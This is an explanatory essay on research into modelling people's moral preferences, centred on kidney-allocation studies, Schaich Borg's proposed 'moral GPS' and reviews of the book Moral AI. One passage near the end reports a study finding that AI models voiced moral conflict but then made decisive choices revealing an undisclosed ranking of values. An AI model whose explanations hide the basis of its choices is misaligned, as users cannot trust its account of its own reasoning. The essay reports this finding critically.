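A single survey cannot show whether a person would answer the same way next week, so Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some pairs repeated. When almost everyone agreed on a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they changed them about 10–18% of the time. Psychologists had already found that people change their minds about trolley problems, but those problems set action against inaction. Boerstler and colleagues cited Schaich Borg's 2006 brain scans as evidence that people process such choices differently from a choice between two actions.

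The samples were small, so the team ran a bigger study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. Patients now had eight features. In this repeated pair, four features favor each patient:

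| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Response stability is the number of times a person gave their more common answer to a pair, divided by the number of times they saw it. It ranges from 0.5 to 1, and response instability is 1 minus response stability. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more tradeoffs.

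A person's answer can change even if their weights don't. In the invented example above, the model predicts that a person with fixed weights will choose A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it was higher for harder pairs, for people who used more features, and, less strongly, for people who took longer to answer. But fixed weights plus some noise would also produce more changed answers on hard pairs, since a little noise can change a close decision.

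Their measure of model instability gets closer to a change in values. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then had each pair of models judge 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agreed on 90% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, stability would be 0.8. Some disagreement is inevitable, because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights. Stability also fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but sampling error alone would not normally grow with time.

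The team then split people at the median on both measures. The 147 who were stable on both relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and kept changing how much each one counted.

These differences affected how well an AI could predict people. For each person, the researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry model that used a small neural network to compute each patient's score. The models' average error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was only 0.05 for GPT-2, an early language model that the team fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group. Some gap is unavoidable, since a model that always gives the same answer to a pair cannot fully match a person whose answer changes. More worryingly, the Bradley-Terry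 models' errors for the least stable group grew as people moved further from the questions used in training. This happened in three of four tests, all within days.

### Thresholds and other shortcuts

Prediction can also fail because the model's formula doesn't match how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about how they would choose between patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot capture. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, whereas a linear model gives the fourth dependent as much weight as the first. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial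 human oversight. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

Later that year, Cyrus Cousins, Vijay Keswani, Conitzer, Hoda Heidari, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong built a model with room for such shortcuts. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins and colleagues describe a decision in two stages. A person first "edits" each feature, perhaps by ignoring it or reducing it to yes or no, and then compares the edited patients. In the basic version,

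P(A) = σ( Σ [h_F(A_F) − h_F(B_F)] )

where h_F is the editing rule for feature F and σ turns the total into a probability. If every rule simply multiplies the feature by a weight and σ is the logistic function, the result is the linear Bradley-Terry model. A further version lets the rule for one feature depend on another.

In the rules fitted to one participant's choices, having one dependent rather than none made a large difference, and having a second made a much smaller one. Years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered. In a standard logistic model, dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly mattered, but the model did not capture the thresholds.

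The new model was hardly more accurate than logistic regression, however. It predicted 90% of choices in both 2024 stability studies, while logistic regression predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. The new model's advantage is that it can capture thresholds and still be interpretable. The best evidence that it finds the right rules comes from five simulated decision-makers, because the researchers had written their rules and could compare them with the model's. With real people, a good fit does not prove that anyone follows the model's rules. The researchers also say they still need to test whether users understand and trust the models.

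### Which preferences, and whose

If a person's answers change, an AI could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, or some combination. Keswani and colleagues think this should depend on why the answers changed. Someone who comes to rely on fewer features may be tired, which would make the earlier answers a better guide, or may have worked out what matters to them, which would make the later ones better. The researchers concede that the answers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and they want future studies to ask people for their reasons.

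Asking people how they decide also has problems, because those with the most stable answers tended to say they used more features than their choices reflected. An AI would then have to follow either what they said or what they did. Cousins and colleagues similarly ask whether an AI should copy how people actually decide or how they would ideally like to decide.

Another objection is that lay people's choices about invented patients are a poor basis for policy. Freedman and colleagues largely agree, and do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. Their online participants may not represent the public, and had no expert advice about, for example, the outlook for skin cancer in remission. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part. But they point out that exchanges already use weights, which committees often set in an ad hoc and opaque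 way, and that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much a patient's children should count. This is a good argument for including the public, but not for letting a survey decide the weights. Researchers are already extending the approach to other organs, as in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026).

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and they may prefer something unjust. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rogowski and John (2024), who argue that combining individual preferences may not produce a fair or socially valuable way to allocate care. Freedman and colleagues address this problem by letting people rule out features before anyone compares patients. Most of their participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, so it was left out of the algorithm. The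 researchers admit that this reduces bias but that subtler forms can remain. The safeguard also depends on public opinion, because a feature was included if more people said to consider it than said to leave it out. In a more prejudiced population, race might have been included too. The method needs some limit that does not come from the survey, such as a law against discrimination.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove that comparisons of single cases can entirely miss priorities that apply to a whole policy. A person might favor the younger patient in every pair and still object to a policy under which old people almost never get a kidney. This matters for kidney allocation because in the 2020 simulations, small preferences between patients added up to large differences in who found a donor, and the survey had not asked anyone about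 those overall effects. Flanigan and Si would keep pairwise comparisons but also let people say when they are torn, which in their simulations often reduced the number of questions needed. They would also ask people directly what they want from the policy as a whole.

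## Her public case for moral AI, and the objections

Schaich Borg hopes that models like the ones her group fits to kidney choices could also help individuals make better decisions. She made this case at a National Academies workshop on AI and neuroscience in March 2024. In her slides, she cited signs that machines were learning about morality, such as Delphi, an AI whose answers to ethical questions human raters found acceptable 92% of the time. But she said that both language models and people sometimes behave unethically, according to the National Academies' *Research and Development Considerations for Neuroscience and AI* (2024). She suggested that each might help the other.

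Her group combines the moral choices of diverse people into interpretable models and uses these to constrain what an AI does. She also proposed a "moral GPS" to help people, a tool that would give users advice based on a model of their own calm, considered moral judgments. The advice in her earlier project for the Templeton World Charity Foundation was instead to come from the pooled judgments of many people.

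### From training to warning

In her description, a user who is calm and has time to think designs and trains the model, then corrects it through an interactive interface. When the user later faces a real decision, the tool shows what their "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would think is right, and flags choices that don't fit the model well. Schaich Borg suggested using it for decisions about scarce medical resources, job applications and promotions.

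Here is an invented example about hiring. On a quiet morning, a manager compares 40 pairs of imaginary applicants, and a computer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. The manager reads the weights and is surprised to find a penalty for gaps in employment. Many people have gaps because they were ill or caring for a child, and the manager doesn't think this should count against them, so they change the weight to zero. Weeks later, they have to choose between two real people:

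| Feature | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample, out of 100 | 0.1 per point | 70 | 82 |
| Years of experience | 0.2 per year | 5 | 6 |
| Referral from an employee | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Gap in employment | −0.9, corrected to 0 | No | Yes |

At the end of a long day of interviews, the manager picks A. With the original weights, the candidates would have tied and the tool would not have flagged the choice. With the corrected weights, the log odds in favor of B are 12 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the model gives a 71% chance that the calm manager would choose B. The tool flags the choice and shows that B's advantage comes mostly from the work sample. The manager might realize they gave too much credit to a friend's referral. Or they might have learned something in the interview that the model leaves out, and stick with A.

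Schaich Borg claims that when users can understand and correct a model, it becomes more accurate and they become clearer about what they think is right and wrong, and why. On her slide, a user thinks, "I didn't know I thought that!" But removing the penalty brings the model closer to what the manager endorses while probably making it worse at predicting the 40 choices the manager actually made. Anyone testing the tool would have to say which kind of accuracy they were measuring.

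In March 2024 her group was still developing the moral GPS, and it does not appear to have published a test of a complete version since. It has published parts, such as the 2025 model that can represent thresholds. Other parts are harder, such as choosing which questions to ask. A busy user won't answer hundreds of them, so the program should pick the most informative ones, a method called active learning. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method relies on assumptions that may not hold for moral preferences, since people can be indecisive and answer similar cases differently.

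Schaich Borg is also concerned with the interface. The National Academies' *Exploring Future Opportunities for Continued Collaboration* (2024) credits her and two other speakers with the point that a GPS needs a screen with clear directions as much as it needs a good mapping algorithm. In 2019, she worried about how a doctor would take a computer's criticism.

### Objectivity, bias and fairness

A workshop participant asked whether AI could produce moral qualities that humans would want to adopt. Schaich Borg answered that some people think moral judgments should be objective and mathematical, in which case an AI could make better, less biased judgments than humans. She does not hold this view herself, but she hopes that rigorously tested AI could help people with decisions that are less strictly mathematical.

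Another participant asked how to keep AI systems from copying the human biases on the internet. Schaich Borg said that researchers should first build accurate models that can track these biases, and then consider what they want to correct. In the herCAREER interview *How AI is teaching us to overthink our morality*, she explained why correction is difficult. She said there are more than 20 official definitions of fairness, and someone has to choose one. A company that wants its hiring to be fair to women must decide whether this means equal access or making up for past discrimination. She thinks society has to answer such questions outside AI too.

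Measuring first makes sense, because nobody can correct a bias they haven't found. But researchers need some idea of fairness before they measure, to decide which groups and outcomes to compare. Measuring a bias also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Schaich Borg told herCAREER that developers could counteract many biases technically, and added, "The real problem is that we don't."

### From published principles to products

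At the workshop, she warned that technical tools are not enough to ensure that people use AI ethically. She had already argued this in two single-author papers. In *Four investment areas for ethical AI*, Schaich Borg (2021) pointed to mounting evidence that neither ethical principles nor technical tools had much effect on the AI that companies build. She called this the "publication-to-practice gap" and argued that society must invest in four connected areas together to close it.

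In *The AI Field Needs Translational Ethical AI Research*, Schaich Borg (2022) argues that AI researchers have a moral duty to build a subfield of "translational" research, which gathers evidence on how to get laboratory results into use. AI researchers had responded to public concern with principles and then tools, but neither had changed daily practice much. Medicine and ecology once had similar gaps between discoveries and what people used, and both fields invested heavily in translational research. In AI, the subfield would study, for example, why a product team ignores a bias test that worked well in a paper, and what would get the team to run it.

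Other research supports her diagnosis. In a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading ethics guidelines did not change the decisions of software engineers or computer science students in eleven scenarios. The review *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* also found that guidelines fail to affect practice, partly because they are abstract, success is hard to measure, and companies have too few people who argue for ethics internally.

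The last chapter of *Moral AI*, the 2024 book she wrote with Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, takes up the same gap. In *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a Polish review of the book, Damian Szczęch (2025) summarizes the chapter's explanation: the principles are not law, developers have little training in moral decisions, and they are under pressure to make a profitable product quickly. After the launch, they spend their time extending the product rather than fixing its ethical problems. She and her co-authors call for wider use of moral AI tools, shared knowledge of what works, ethics training, discussion with users, and public policy.

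The book partly concedes a weakness in the comparison with medicine. Medical researchers can often judge a new practice by whether patients live longer or recover faster, but there is no accepted measure of an AI product's moral impact. Schaich Borg seems to see this as a problem to solve. The notes to her May 2025 interview on the Behavioral Design Podcast, *Building Moral AI with Jana Schaich Borg*, list the need for AI "KPIs", the performance targets that companies set for their staff. A target might get managers' attention, but a team can meet a poor target without making its product more ethical.

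A different criticism is that the gap is the wrong thing to worry about. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* (2024) objects to people who want to close it for instrumental reasons, such as faster adoption or greater trust, and who expect clear rules or hired ethicists to do so. It proposes instead that the people involved reflect together on what their principles require. This is a fair warning about a company that wants an ethics checklist so it can launch sooner, but it applies less to Schaich Borg, who asks for compromise and collaboration across fields and doubts that tools are enough.

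She also wants regulation. She told herCAREER that it would always be too slow and never sufficient, but without it "there is no chance." Her moral GPS is a technical tool from academic research, so it would face the same gap.

### *Moral AI* and its reviewers

In *Moral AI*, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer argue that people can build and use AI safely and ethically if they think carefully about the values they put into it. Most chapters address a question, such as whether AI can be safe, respect privacy or be fair. In the chapter on responsibility, they discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. They consider the responsibility of the woman in the driver's seat, the pedestrian, the developers, Uber, the state government and the AI itself. They don't settle who was to blame, but argue that while responsibility stays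 this unclear, nobody has enough reason to make the systems safer, and victims may struggle to get compensation.

Chapter 6 asks whether AI can incorporate human morality. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program, the authors object to top-down rules because they can conflict, as when a surgeon has duties to two patients who need the only available kidney. Bottom-up training from examples has other problems. There may be too few examples, or they may come from people whose views others find abhorrent, and the AI may be unable to explain its conclusions. The authors propose combining the two approaches.

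Their example is kidney allocation, with an extra step to deal with ignorance. After people choose between patients, researchers test what they know about transplants, teach them what they are missing, and ask again. The researchers use the difference between the two sets of answers to estimate how much ignorance affected the first set, and adjust the algorithm accordingly. Schaich Borg and her coauthors call the result "artificial improved democracy". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had proposed a similar mixed method, without Schaich Borg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), which also used kidneys as the test case and aimed to reduce ignorance, confusion and bias.

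Ethics Unwrapped strongly recommended the book as thorough and accessible to a wide audience. It thought the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility were well done but familiar, and it found the authors slightly less worried than its own writers about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Szczęch praised the clear language and called the idea in chapter 6 novel, but complained that it gets only about 15 pages. He found the book superficial overall and could not tell whom it was for, since developers don't need the introduction to AI and beginners can't act on the advice to developers. He also objected that the authors often write about AI as if it were a conscious agent, after saying they would not settle whether it is one.

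His main objection to the improved democracy is that it tacitly assumes there is one true ethics, because otherwise nobody could say that the adjusted judgments are better. In his view, giving a kidney to patient A is neither better nor worse than giving it to patient B, and either is far better than doing nothing. That claim is too strong. If A would gain 15 years of life and B only one, most people would see a moral difference, and people with different ethics can agree that a judgment is worse if it rests on a factual mistake. He is more convincing when he says that survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on how researchers teach the missing facts, so the improved answers could simply reflect the way those facts were taught.

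### Who does the moral thinking

Many people will worry first that users of a moral GPS will stop thinking for themselves. Schaich Borg answered a similar worry years earlier, when the kidney algorithm was in the news. "We're not advocating that AI replace human decision-making," she said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*. With a moral GPS, the user supplies the values and makes the final decision. Her 2024 interview with Jim Doty on the podcast Into the Magic Shop, *Dr. Jana S. Borg*, covered her case for a "moral growth mindset" rather than a fixed one. She also told herCAREER that people should approach AI with their own moral growth in mind.

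This is a good answer for the training stage, when users have to compare cases and decide whether they stand by their weights. It is weaker for the months that follow, when they mostly see warnings. A driver can follow a GPS for years without learning the way, and a busy doctor might change a decision just to make a warning go away. *Moral AI* warns that people may trust AI too much because it seems scientific. Researchers could test this by letting people use the tool for several months, taking it away, and checking whether they decide better or worse than before.

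### Manipulation and entrenched mistakes

A tool that shows people what they value could also mislead them about their values. In a poster, Chan and colleagues reported as their main finding that even fake AI feedback can influence moral judgments. But in their published experiments, only feedback credited to human experts had a clear effect.

An interpretable model gives some protection, since users could look at the weights and reject an assessment that seemed wrong. But they can't correct the weight of a feature that was left out. A hospital that supplied the tool could omit any consideration it wanted doctors to ignore, and every weight the doctors saw would still be accurate. Independent control over the list of features would help more than displaying the weights more clearly.

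A moral GPS could also entrench its user's mistakes. It guards against fatigue and anger, but some people are prejudiced even when calm. If the manager in the example had approved of the penalty for employment gaps, the tool would have enforced it more consistently than the manager could alone. Schaich Borg's approach of tracking biases before correcting them would reveal the penalty, but the manager would still have to want to change it.

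Her view of morality makes this objection harder to answer. The tool measures decisions against the user's own considered views, so it avoids Szczęch's complaint because it doesn't need to assume one true ethics, but it also provides no basis for judging those views wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks a single morality applies to everyone, could say that a user with such views is mistaken, but he would then have to explain how the tool could detect the mistake. In hiring and medicine, the practical solution is to set legal and professional limits on which factors a user's model may include. Elsewhere, users could at least see how their weights differ from other people's.

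### Advice from general-purpose chatbots

Anyone can now ask a chatbot what to do without training a model. Schaich Borg told the workshop that she was surprised by how well language models do at social tasks. They also have a large practical advantage over a model of kidney choices, which can't advise someone on whether to report a colleague. A chatbot can discuss either problem in ordinary language. Gayle Wittenberg, a neuroscience executive at Janssen, told the same workshop that rule-based models people can read don't perform as well as larger ones. The Duke team's small models beat GPT-2, but GPT-2 is extremely weak by current standards.

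But good advice may not reflect the user's values, or even the values the chatbot expresses. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) proposed assessing the moral abilities of AI models by their expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency. They gave leading models tragic trade-offs. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, the models reported feeling conflicted but then made sweeping, decisive choices that revealed a hidden ranking of values. A user who read only the sympathetic explanation would not learn that ranking, whereas a small interpretable model shows the user its ranking first.

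In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explains the values it trains its Claude models on, whereas a moral GPS would start from each user's own choices.

Schaich Borg has a different worry about chatbots. She told herCAREER that people spend so many hours with them that "we are heading towards a famine of social interaction", though she added that some autistic people and people with post-traumatic stress disorder find an AI easier to talk to. If people also take their moral problems to a chatbot, they may have fewer conversations in which a friend disagrees with them. A moral GPS wouldn't make up for that loss, since it only reflects its user's views.

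Small models therefore still seem useful for decisions that people make repeatedly and may have to justify, such as hiring or allocating organs. For unfamiliar problems, a language model could describe the situation as a set of features, and a small model could apply the user's weights to them. The user could check the weights but would also have to check the description, because a misread fact would distort the advice even if the weights were good.
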